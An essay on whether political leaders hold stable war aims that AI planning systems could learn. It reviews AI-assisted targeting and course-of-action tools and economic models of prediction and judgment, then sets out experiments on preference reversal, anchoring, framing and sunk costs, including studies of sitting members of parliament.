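# Whether political leaders hold stable war aims that an AI could learn

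## War aims and the three ways an AI could learn them

A war aim is the political result a leader wants from a war, such as the return of a lost province or the fall of a hostile government. Capturing a city or sinking a fleet is a military means to that result. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz held that the political object should determine both the military objective and the effort a war deserves. He also held that nobody in his senses starts a war without knowing what he intends to achieve by it.

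Governments often fall short of this. In *Determining Political Objectives*, Vego (2025) recounts how President Harry Truman gave General Douglas MacArthur no clear political objective after China entered the Korean War in October 1950. MacArthur said he was unwilling to order thousands of men to their deaths in a "vacuum" of policy, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, also protested that they needed the objective before they could offer a plan. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney asked General Colin Powell, the Joint Chiefs' chairman, for military options, but Powell insisted on hearing the political objectives first. Vego, a professor at the US Naval War College, thinks Powell was right.

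An AI planner, meaning an AI system that proposes, compares or ranks courses of action in a war, needs to know the war aims, as Powell did. Political leaders may not have settled aims to give it. They may work out what they want while they look at the options, in which case it was natural for Cheney to start with them.

### Preferences, beliefs and constraints

A president might want a province that her country lost two generations ago and a neighbour now holds, but would rather leave it alone than fight and lose. Her preference is this ranking of outcomes, regardless of which ones she thinks she can achieve. Her belief is that the army could take the province in a month. Her constraint is an ally that would cut off her fuel if she attacked. A constraint is anything that rules out or penalises an option whatever the leader wants, including an approaching election or a lack of troops. Her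 possible means include an armoured attack, a blockade and an offer of money.

If the army stays in its barracks, the president may want the province but fear for her fuel supply, want it but expect the army to fail, or have no interest in it. An invasion would be little easier to interpret, since a president who cared nothing for the province might order one to please voters.

Once fighting starts, each side also has minimum terms, the least favourable settlement it would accept to stop fighting at a given moment. These terms change as the side's beliefs change. The president may demand the whole province in March and accept half of it in June because the army has done badly, even though her ranking of outcomes is the same. Clausewitz allowed for this, arguing that a government must give up its object once the effort exceeds the object's value. A change in a leader's demands is therefore,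 by itself, weak evidence of a change in what the leader wants.

### AI in war planning by 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, chose targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a software platform built mainly by Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven combines many streams of intelligence in one map-based display, and Anthropic's language model Claude lets users question and analyse that material in ordinary language. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 strikes over 38 days. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, a former naval intelligence officer, stresses in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) that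 Claude is a decision support system, not a weapon. He says it helps planners sort information and set priorities, while people make the decisions. The Pentagon later fell out with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use and, on 1 May, raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight.

Other programmes support planning above the level of a single strike. MeriTalk reports that under a contract called Thunderforge, Scale AI is to supply agents that simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action for the US commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe. DefenseScoop (2025) listed campaign development and strategic assessment among the intended uses. In June 2026 the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced agents that continuously scan intelligence and turn it into options for commanders,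 who still make every decision. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well any of this works. Kane and Chaudhry note that the department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network.

The public announcements leave open how anyone will tell these agents what a campaign is for, but published designs are more informative. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) tested a planner built on a language model at the US Army's research laboratory, using a battle scenario in the video game StarCraft II. The planner's objective was one sentence telling it to cross a river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize a point in the corner of the map. A person then corrected the plan twice in writing, and both corrections concerned means, such as which aircraft should engage which. The score gave ten points for each unit that crossed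 a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and minus ten for each friendly unit lost or sent back across. Losing one unit to destroy one enemy unit therefore nets zero, and holding the objective earns no points. The experimenters had to set those values themselves, and in a game they could do so without saying why the river mattered.

The Army was still working on the problem in July 2026, when it tried out COA-GPT in a large exercise in California. The programme's manager, Amar Marathe, said in the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) that communicating intent clearly to machines across a scattered team is a major scientific hurdle. The laboratory's answer is an interface that lets leaders sketch on a shared map, which helps a leader who has an intent but struggles to convey it.

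Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose that a language model read the written order from the headquarters above and extract the task, its purpose, the constraints and the end state. In their example, the task is to secure an area and the purpose is to let the forces behind move through it. Every unit takes its purpose from the unit above, but the political leader at the top of the chain has no order to read. The paper doesn't cover that level because strategy involves diplomacy and politics.

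Newer systems take looser instructions. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) quotes a Pentagon call, with a $100 million prize, for software that lets commanders direct autonomous vehicles by stating "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. Davidovic, a philosopher, argues that agents built on language models would interpret such an instruction, break it into goals of their own and reorder those goals as the situation changes. An order to keep air superiority over one sector could lead an agent to set its own goals for surveillance and interception. The agent would fill in more of the aim when the order was vaguer.

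The Iran war showed a clear gap between means and aim. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, claimed that his forces achieved their military objectives in under forty days, according to the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces, the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade, and there was no sign of the conclusive victory that the US administration had often declared. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that the targeting systems serve to produce as many valuable military targets as possible and do not address whether more and faster strikes bring strategic success.

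### Prediction and judgment

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Lindsay had described this gap in general terms before the war. Their *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction fills in missing information, such as whether a vehicle in a photograph is a missile launcher. Judgment means deciding how much each outcome is worth. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* gives the example of a machine that can estimate the chance of rain, while a person must decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella.

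The economic argument is that when one good becomes cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use with it, as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. Machine learning lowers the price of prediction, so judgment becomes more valuable. If a commander can specify in advance what to do in every case, machines can carry out that one judgment. Otherwise, someone must make a new judgment for each new prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to suit logistics, which has plentiful data and clear goals. They expect it to suit strategy and command least, because data are sparse and judgment is difficult. They call defining the utility function (the statement of how much each outcome is worth) the "consummate act of judgment". In war, that means setting the objectives and the limits on force.

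Goldfarb had earlier worked out the underlying logic with two other economists in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb 2018). In their model, a decision-maker chooses an action *x* whose payoff *u*(*x*, *θ*) depends on an uncertain state of the world, *θ*. Textbook theory treats *u* as known, so the only difficulty is predicting *θ*. Agrawal and colleagues instead assume that the decision-maker learns what an action is worth in a given state only by thinking about it, which takes time and effort.

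The simplest version has two states, with probabilities *μ* and 1 − *μ*. A safe action pays *S* in both. A risky action pays either *R* or *r* in each state, where *R* > *S* > *r*, and before any thought the decision-maker gives a chance *v* that it pays *R*. The expected payoff of the risky action is then

*μ*[*vR* + (1 − *v*)*r*] + (1 − *μ*)[*vR* + (1 − *v*)*r*] = *vR* + (1 − *v*)*r*

and *μ* has dropped out. To someone who has not worked out what the outcomes are worth, the risky action looks equally good in both states, so learning which state will occur cannot change the choice.

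To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the safe action is to halt at the enemy's border, the risky one is to march on the capital, and the enemy government either collapses or survives. Let *S* = 4, *R* = 10, *r* = −10, and *v* = *μ* = ½.

| | No forecast | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Leader has not judged the outcomes | 4 | 4 |
| Leader has judged both outcomes | 5.5 | 7 |

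Without judgment, marching is worth 0 on average, so the leader halts and gets 4, whatever the forecast. With judgment but no forecast, the leader marches only if marching is better than halting in both states, which happens a quarter of the time. With both, the leader marches whenever marching is better in the state that is coming. The forecast therefore adds 1.5 to the leader's average payoff, ignoring the effort of thinking, but only if the leader has judgment. For example, a president who is certain that the enemy government will collapse still has to decide whether she wants a collapsed country next door.

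Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgment reinforce each other only when judgment is not too difficult. If judgment takes too much effort, leaders skip it and don't benefit from good forecasts. This is a problem in war, where Goldfarb and Lindsay consider judgment notoriously hard. Another difficulty, based on Davidovic's argument, is that agents that interpret goals for themselves may leave people little room to exercise judgment just as the need for it grows.

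The model also rests on two assumptions. The first is that an AI cannot work out a person's utility function. Agrawal and colleagues wrote in 2018 that AI had no way to do this beyond rudimentary experiments, but researchers have since built methods that attempt it. The second is that thinking finds a payoff that already exists. This is close to what psychologists and economists call discovered preference, the view that people have underlying preferences that practice and feedback bring out. On the rival view, constructed preference, people form a preference as they are asked about it or make a choice. Two ways of thinking about the same settlement might then produce two different values for it, and there would be no single *u* to learn.

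### Words, choices and answers

An AI planner could look for a leader's aims in three places. The most obvious is the leader's words, which a language model can read in speeches, orders, minutes of meetings and diaries. But the stated aim, which a leader declares in public, may differ from the private aim, which the leader tells advisers or records in confidence. Confidential records are often sparse, too. Vego observes that political leaders often refuse to write down their ideas, for fear that opponents will use them if things go wrong.

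Choices are harder to fake, because a leader who turns down a peace offer and sends another division has given something up to do so. Economists treat what people choose among the available options as their revealed preference. In machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning works back from observed behaviour to the goal it serves, written as a numerical reward function. But as the example of the president and her idle army shows, several combinations of preference, belief and constraint can lead to the same act, and formal proofs show that there are limits to how far behaviour alone can separate them. There is also little data on wars, since few leaders decide more than once whether to invade a given country.

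The third source is elicitation, which is any procedure for getting people to say what they want, such as asking them to rank possible settlements or compare them in pairs. Its advantage is that the questioner can set the conditions, for example by stipulating that the army will succeed and that the ally will not object, and can ask about settlements that no enemy has yet offered. Leaders may still lie or refuse to spend the time. Their answers may also show framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are described differently.

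### Fixed aims, lasting priorities, or aims formed from options

How much an AI can learn from any of these sources depends on what leaders have in mind. One hypothesis is that their aims are fixed, though they may hide them. On this view, a president ranks the possible outcomes before the war and keeps to that ranking, whatever she tells the newspapers. Her private statements from different years should agree, and her minimum terms should change only with news from the front. An AI planner would then need to uncover any hidden aims, and enough confidential papers might let it do so.

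A looser hypothesis is that leaders hold a few lasting priorities, such as the safety of the state or their own hold on office, and derive particular war aims from them as circumstances change. Vego recommends a similar procedure, in which a government surveys the situation, lists possible objectives and tests them against enduring national interests, which he grades as vital, major or peripheral. Under this hypothesis, aims may change often, but someone who knew the leader's priorities and had the same information should be able to predict the changes. But broad priorities can justify almost any aim after the event, and Vego concedes that the line between vital and major interests can blur. An AI planner would learn very little from a leader's priorities unless they ruled out some aims in advance.

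If leaders form their aims as options appear, the president has never ranked the outcomes. She has a grievance about the province and a general wish to look strong, and she forms an aim when her staff show her three plans. A fourth plan, or different names for the same three, could have led her to a different aim. An AI planner would have nothing definite to learn beforehand, and if it drafted the options, it would be helping to create the aim it was supposed to serve.

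"Stable" therefore has several meanings, and the hypotheses part company over which of them hold.

| | Asked again later, with no news | Same options, new wording | One more option added | After important news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed aims | Same aim | Same aim | Ranking of the old options unchanged | Minimum terms may move; the aim stays |
| Lasting priorities | Same aim | Same aim | Ranking of the old options unchanged | The aim may change, in a direction the priorities imply |
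| Aims formed from options | May differ | May differ | Ranking of the old options may change | May change in ways that earlier answers do not foretell |

News arrives constantly in a real war, so the historical record seldom meets the conditions in the first three columns. Experiments can meet them, but usually with people who are not running a war. The evidence also has to show that a leader held the aim before the options arose. Persistence after a decision is poor evidence of this, because a leader who formed an aim in one afternoon may keep it for years once he has announced it.

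The answer may differ from one war to another, even for the same leader. According to Vego, a political objective is most valuable when a country's survival is at stake, as Ukraine's was when Russia invaded in 2022. A leader in that position very likely wants the country to survive before seeing any list of options, though how much territory to trade for peace is far less settled. In a distant war over a peripheral interest, a leader may not have thought about the outcomes until an adviser described them.

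## Experiments on whether people have preferences before they are asked

Experimenters can present the same options to the same person in two ways and compare the answers, which historians of war cannot do. Most subjects are students, and the options are bets, job offers or bottles of wine. The results are still relevant to war aims, because if people lack settled preferences about familiar things, leaders may well lack them about wars.

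### The bet people choose and the bet they price higher

Two psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute ran the best-known experiment of this kind. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 male undergraduates pairs of bets like this one:

- **Safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- **Long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

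On average, the safe bet pays $3.95 per play and the long shot pays $3.94. The students first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again one at a time. For each, they imagined owning a ticket to play it and named the lowest price they would accept for the ticket. Someone who would rather play the safe bet ought to ask more for it than for the long shot.

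The table shows the answers for six pairs of bets, as shares of all answers.

| | Higher price on the safe bet | Higher price on the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Students chose the safe bet about half the time, but in five out of six of those cases they then put a higher price on the long shot. This pattern is called preference reversal. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet. Students rated their preferences just as strong when they reversed as when they were consistent, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

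Carelessness cannot explain the table. Suppose each student has one true preference in each pair, which governs both tasks, but sometimes slips. Let *p* be the chance that the student truly prefers the safe bet, *r* the chance of a slip when choosing and *s* the chance of a slip when pricing. Call the four cells of the table *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, reading from left to right and top to bottom. Then

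(*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*) = (1 − 2*r*)(1 − 2*s*)

*ad* − *bc* = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*r*)(1 − 2*s*)

Dividing the second line by the first gives *p*(1 − *p*), which cannot exceed 0.25, but the ratio in the table is about 0.29. Sampling error might account for a small excess, but if *p*(1 − *p*) were really 0.25, then *p* would be one half and the two kinds of reversal would be equally common, whereas one was almost fourteen times as common as the other.

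Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people process a bet differently when pricing it than when choosing between bets. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough. The students' prices for the long shots averaged $3.56 above what the bets were worth over many plays, while their prices for the safe bets averaged 7 cents below. When choosing, people have no such starting point and pay more attention to the odds. One participant said he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the points when pricing, "which gave me two different perspectives on the problem".

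He was one of 14 students who took more care over their answers than most people take over a survey. They played for real money on a roulette wheel, made each decision three times and were reminded of their earlier answers before the last one. Six of them still reversed their preferences whenever they could, and five did so sometimes. The experimenters then interviewed these eleven and tried to persuade them to change their answers. Six did so after a little persuasion, three did so after the interviewer showed them how she could keep taking their points indefinitely, and two refused to change anything.

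Lichtenstein and Slovic made available a transcript of one such conversation. The student had priced a long shot at 550 points and a safe bet at 400, but had chosen the safe bet all three times. Lichtenstein had him buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and sell that back to her for 401. This left him with no bet and 149 points poorer, and she could start again. He saw the point at once and laughed. But he would not lower his price for the long shot below 400, because it was worth more than that to him, and he would not say that he would be happier playing it. His prices and his choices were both sincere, but no single ranking of the two bets fitted them.

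The psychologists repeated the experiment on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer and players who staked their own money. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, analysed 53 complete games by 44 people, including seven casino dealers. When players chose the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 81% of the time. The casino version also included bets that players could expect to lose, for which they named the price they would pay to avoid playing. When players chose the long shot from a pair of these bets, they paid more to avoid it than to avoid the other bet 76% of the time, as the psychologists had predicted. This rules out the idea that people inflate their prices because they enjoy playing. The stakes were modest, though, and nobody chose chips worth more than 25 cents.

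### Why the two answers should agree

Theories of rational choice assume that a person's ranking of options does not depend on how someone asks for it, which Slovic (1995) calls procedure invariance in *The Construction of Preference*. A second principle, description invariance, is that rewording the options should not change the ranking. Framing effects violate it. If either principle fails, there is no single utility function for an observer to recover, at least from those answers.

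Reversals might also have occurred because people rank things in a circle, preferring the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $5 in cash, and $5 in cash to the safe bet. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) separated the two explanations in *The causes of preference reversal*. They found that about 10% of the reversals came from circular rankings and 90% from a failure of procedure invariance. Nearly two-thirds of the reversals came solely from people overpricing the long shot, meaning that they preferred the amount of cash they had named as its worth to the bet itself.

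Their explanation is that people give more weight to information in the same form as the answer. A price is in dollars, so the dollar prize influences it more than the odds do. According to Slovic, when experimenters replaced money prizes with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without gambles. Offered $1,600 in eighteen months or $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash value on the later one.

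The same effect could influence a president choosing between two peace settlements. If her staff ask which she prefers, she may think mostly about which one will last. If they ask how many more months of fighting each is worth, she may give more weight to the square kilometres each offers, because months and square kilometres are both quantities. The experiments do not prove that this happens with heads of government, and the drop from 41% to 24% suggests that the effect is weaker where money is not involved. Still, an AI planner that learned a leader's aims from one form of question could not assume that another form would give the same result.

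### Three umpires

Slovic quotes a 1990 passage in which Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler compare three views of people's values to three baseball umpires, whose job is to rule on each pitch. The first umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them. On this view, values exist in the way that body temperature does, and people report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. The second says he calls pitches as they are, which corresponds to people knowing their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third says that pitches "ain't nothing" until he calls them, which corresponds to people constructing their values in the process of being asked.

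Tversky and Thaler thought the research best fitted the view that people construct their values when asked. If a leader knows her war aims as she knows the multiplication table, an AI planner can just ask her, provided she is honest. If her aims exist but she perceives them imperfectly, as she does her body temperature, the planner needs several measurements and some way to correct for bias. If she constructs them, her answer may depend on how the planner asks.

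Preference reversal is strong evidence against the view that people know their preferences as directly as they know the multiplication table. It is weaker evidence against the view that preferences exist but are measured with error, since two thermometers can disagree about a patient who has a definite temperature. One could argue that the students really did prefer the safe bet and that pricing measured this preference badly. Tversky and his colleagues avoided this claim, pointing out that nothing makes choice the true measure and price the distorted one. To argue that people had no preference before they were asked, one needs evidence that something plainly irrelevant can determine the value they give.

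### Arbitrary prices in an orderly pattern

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then gave the most they would pay. The students knew that they might really have to buy something based on either answer.

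The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. The pattern held for all six products. Although these meaningless numbers strongly affected how much students offered, over 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better of two wines more than the other.

The experimenters suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices rather than a single price. A student might be willing to pay between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine. If the first price she considers is $25, which is within her range, almost anything might decide whether she accepts it. Once she has said yes, she treats her answer as a precedent and keeps her later prices consistent with it, so a better wine must be worth more than $25. Ariely and his colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness.

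They found the same effect with unpleasant noises, which have no market price that people could remember. Some of the 132 participants, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first considered whether they would listen to a 30-second screech again for 10 cents, and others whether they would do it for 50 cents. They then said how much they would need to be paid to hear sounds lasting 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those first asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, and those first asked about 10 cents wanted about 40. Everyone had already heard the sound, so they did not lack information about it. Across six experiments, experience with the product did not reduce the effect, and market trading did not always reduce it.

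The differences for the keyboard may be larger than those found elsewhere, since each fifth of the class held only about eleven people. Ariely and his colleagues show that choices can be orderly because people remember what they chose before, whereas economists often take orderly choices as a sign that people are acting on underlying values. A president who refused to give up a port in the first round of talks might refuse in every later round, and ask for more in return for a bigger port. An AI planner that studied only her later decisions would find a consistent aim and no sign that her first refusal had depended on the figure in that morning's briefing.

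### Preferences that grow at the moment of decision

Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, measured what people wanted before a decision, just after it and some time later. The 28 students in their first experiment rated features of a job, such as a private office or a long commute, on a scale from −5 to +5. They then chose between two job offers. One had a private office, an 18-minute commute, little holiday and a salary slightly below average. The other paid slightly more and had better holidays, but came with a cubicle and a 35-minute commute.

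When students rated the features again straight after choosing, their ratings had shifted to favour the job they had picked. For example, those who took the better-paid job now found the salary more attractive and the cubicle less of a drawback. A week later, the ratings had returned to their starting level. In a second experiment, with 82 students and an extra pair of jobs, this happened within about 15 minutes in three of the four groups of choosers.

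Simon and colleagues think this shift helps people choose between nearly equal options by exaggerating the difference between them. The students' first ratings already favoured the job they later chose, so the exaggeration did not reverse anyone's leanings. This is good evidence that they had some sort of preferences before seeing the offers, even if those preferences were too weak to make the choice easy.

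The day of a decision is therefore a bad time to measure a leader's aims. If a president decides to invade a province, the minutes of that meeting may record a much stronger desire for it than she had felt the week before or would feel a month later. An AI planner would do better to compare papers written before, during and after the decision. But leaders' exaggerated preferences might last much longer than those of the students, who had nothing at stake and whose decision was over once they had made it. Simon and colleagues warn that people may keep rebuilding their preferences when they keep coming back to a decision, as when someone who regrets buying a car thinks of it at every petrol station. Leaders come back to their wars every day, and usually have to defend them in public.

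### What people leave out

A preference can also change because people forget to consider something that matters to them. In *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, Weber and Johnson argue that people work out what they want by asking themselves a series of questions and answering from memory. Someone selling a house first recalls its good points, while a buyer may begin with its faults. Recalling some things makes it harder, for a while, to recall competing ones, so a seller who thinks of the garden may then overlook the damp in the cellar. If both had thought of everything, their valuations might have been closer.

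On this account, people build their preferences from considerations already in memory, but each attempt brings back a different selection. Weber and Johnson also think that asking can change what is in memory. They cite research in which a single question about whether people intended to buy a computer raised purchases by about a third over the following months.

People may give little weight even to a consideration they remember if it is hard to judge alone. Ariely and his colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers about two political candidates. The first would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the second would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged the candidates separately favoured the first, presumably because they had no idea whether either number was large. People who saw both together preferred the second, deciding that the extra jobs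 outweighed the conviction.

So a president who names two aims for her war may have four. If nobody mentions refugees, she may approve a plan that drives a million people across a border, and then find that she minds very much. An AI planner would be wrong to assume that she does not care about an aim missing from her instructions. It could prompt her with a list of possible aims, but the order and wording of the list would affect her answer.

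### The case for discovered preferences

Economists challenged these findings. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott described experiments designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that people may behave oddly when they know the experimenters are psychologists. They paid people according to their decisions, let them say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions. To their surprise, the reversals persisted. Slovic recounts that other economists then raised the stakes or put the cash on the desk in front of the participants, and still found reversals.

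Two later teams, Chu and Chu in 1990 and Cox and Grether in 1994, did get rid of reversals. They used markets in which people made the same kind of decision repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money if they were inconsistent. This supports the discovered-preference view, which Plott put forward in 1996, that an inconsistent first answer shows only that the person is new to the task. On this view, the price a student gives for an unfamiliar bet the first time tells us little about human preferences.

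Milder kinds of practice help less. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Kim and Hoffman let people watch the bets being played before they decided anything. Those who then chose the safe bet also priced it higher on average, but individual reversals of the usual kind were still more common than the opposite kind.

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) argue in *Constructing Stable Preferences* that people construct their preferences in an unfamiliar field, and that these preferences become stable with experience. They tested this on 84 students, using annoying noises that differed in loudness, length and the number of points earned for listening. Before the main task, one group read descriptions of the noises and another also heard them. A third group made easy choices, in which one noise was plainly the better deal, and a fourth made hard choices with real trade-offs. Everyone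 then made 45 choices between pairs of new noises, hearing each one they picked, and rated all the noises at the end.

In the group that had only heard the noises beforehand, 35% of the early choices contradicted the final ratings, but only 21% of the last ones did. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard trade-offs stabilise preferences fastest. The evidence for that is thin, because the total number of contradictions did not differ significantly between the groups they compared. The measure is also a problem, because the choices made just before the final rating would match it best even if someone's tastes were simply drifting. There is firmer evidence that students who began with easy choices were much more confident than those who began with hard ones, but no more consistent. A leader may likewise be certain about what he wants because he has not yet had to give anything up for it.

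Discovery and construction are hard to tell apart because both predict that practice will make people consistent. People who lose money in a market for contradicting themselves could be discovering their true ranking, or they could be learning to pick a ranking and stick to it. A better test would start people from different arbitrary numbers and check whether their answers converge with practice, as they should if practice uncovers an existing value. Ariely and his colleagues found that experience with the noises did not wear away the effect of the first number, which supports construction, although their participants had only minutes of practice.

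Recent data give some support to each side. López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024), in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, tested 325 people in Madrid and Montpellier on three pairs of bets each. When participants chose the safe bet, they then priced the long shot higher in 27% of cases. This is far below the 83% found in 1971, though the bets were different and participants could say that they were indifferent. Two-thirds of the participants never reversed, and 14 people accounted for a quarter of the reversals. Participants who kept a written record of their earlier answers reversed no less often, and if anything more often. Many people therefore give matching answers to at least a few questions, and those who don't are not just forgetting what they said.

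Pooled results also suggest that a person's preferences are hard to measure once and for all. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers on how people take risks. Average behaviour followed familiar patterns, but the answers varied systematically with the method of asking, and much of the large variation between studies remained unexplained. Nitsch and colleagues (2022) examined the scores that economists use to measure how consistent a person's choices are, and found them unreliable in eight datasets covering more than 1,600 people. This does not show that people's wants change, but it means that a test of consistency is a poor guide to whether a particular person, such as a head of government, will be consistent next time.

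### From bets and jobs to wars

The experiments that removed preference reversals relied on repetition, quick feedback and penalties. War brings terrible penalties but little repetition or quick feedback. A leader may decide on one invasion in a lifetime, learn the result years later, and never find out what would have happened otherwise. If people discover their preferences through practice, as the discovered-preference view holds, then most leaders go to war before they have had enough practice to discover theirs.

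War aims also tend to require the judgment that people found hardest to make, which is how much of one thing to give up for another. The business students could easily rank two wines, and a president can easily say that she prefers a whole province to half of it, or a war with few dead to a war with many. It is harder for her to say how many deaths the other half of the province is worth. An AI planner needs some such exchange rate to compare two plans, and the Army's experimenters had to set one when they decided how many points to subtract for each unit lost in StarCraft. The preference experiments suggest that the president may have only a wide range in mind, and that the first figure anyone mentions could decide where in that range she ends up.

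On the other hand, the students answered alone and within minutes, whereas governments often argue about a war for months before starting one. Staff officers and diplomats can force a leader to face hard trade-offs, and people from different departments are unlikely to forget the same things. In the 1971 interviews, nine of the eleven students changed at least one answer when pressed, which is a small indication of what argument can do. Nobody can say whether those nine had discovered what they really wanted or had only adjusted their answers to satisfy the interviewer. Advisers have the same ambiguous effect on a president, but many of them, unlike the interviewer, want something from her decision.

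Later debate also cannot undo some effects of the first paper. Whoever writes it decides whether to present one plan or three, whether to ask the president to choose a plan or set a limit on casualties, and which number appears at the top. Months of careful discussion may then produce detailed and consistent aims that still depend on those choices. If an AI planner drafts the paper, it may later infer from the president's decisions an aim that it had suggested to her.

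## Experiments on politicians, officials and officers

Most people in those experiments were students, who have had little practice at making important decisions, whereas politicians make them for a living. If practice brings out people's underlying preferences, politicians should give steadier answers than the public, and much of political science assumes that they do. But the kind of person who runs for office, and the pressures of the job, might instead make errors of judgment worse. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) tested both expectations by giving decision problems to sitting members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel.

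### One outbreak in two wordings

Their first problem was a famous one by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 600 people, and there are two programmes to fight it. Some participants read that the first will save 200 people, while the second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. With the first, 400 people will die. With the second, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

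Let *u*(*n*) be the value someone places on *n* survivors. Under either wording, this person should choose the sure programme if

*u*(200) > ⅓*u*(600) + ⅔*u*(0)

and the gamble if the inequality runs the other way. Someone who switches between the wordings therefore has no single *u* that fits both answers. In the original experiment, 28% chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 78% when they read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and that each further gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. Saving 600 people therefore seems less than three times as good as saving 200, so people prefer a certain 200 to a one-third chance of 600. In the same way, 600 deaths seem less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so people would rather gamble than accept 400 deaths for certain.

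In 2014 Sheffer's team gave the problem to 154 members of parliament, each of whom saw one wording. According to Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren’t Better Decision Makers* (2014), 82% of Belgian, 68% of Israeli and 79% of Canadian members chose the risky programme when the wording was about deaths, compared with 40%, 53% and 34% when it was about lives saved. The published estimates in *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* are all within one percentage point of these figures, and also cover 1,557 citizens who answered the same problem online. The table shows the share who chose the risky programme.

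| | Members: lives saved | Members: deaths | Citizens: lives saved | Citizens: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 41% | 83% | 32% | 74% |
| Canada | 34% | 79% | 37% | 72% |
| Israel | 53% | 69% | 39% | 66% |
| All | 41% | 80% | 36% | 71% |

Changing the wording shifted members' answers by 39 percentage points and citizens' by 35, so members were no steadier than citizens. Members saw one of the two wordings at random, so roughly 39% or more of them would have answered differently if they had seen the other one. The Israeli result is weak, because only 29 members took part and the difference between the wordings could be due to chance.

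Suppose an enemy holds all of the president's province and offers to return half. Her staff could describe the offer as recovering half the province or as giving up the other half. The second description makes fighting on more attractive, just as the wording about deaths made the gamble more attractive. An AI planner summarising the offer would have to choose one description or give both.

### Money already spent and plans already in place

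A second round in 2015 used three other problems and more people. In the first problem, a government lent $500 million to small businesses and expected to get it all back, but is short by either $50 million or $200 million. The department in charge asks for another $100 million, which it says will recover the shortfall and pay for itself. Of 382 members, 84% voted to extend the programme, compared with 71% of 4,415 citizens.

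Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians are more prone to the sunk-cost error, which is continuing to invest in something because of what has already been invested, but the evidence is mixed. Someone who ignored past spending and believed the forecast would also have voted to extend the programme, since $100 million would bring in $150 million or $300 million. People trying to recover past spending should have been more willing to extend after the large loss, yet 86% of members extended after the small loss and 81% after the large one, a difference that could be due to chance. Members may have more trust in government programmes, or in departments' forecasts, than citizens do.

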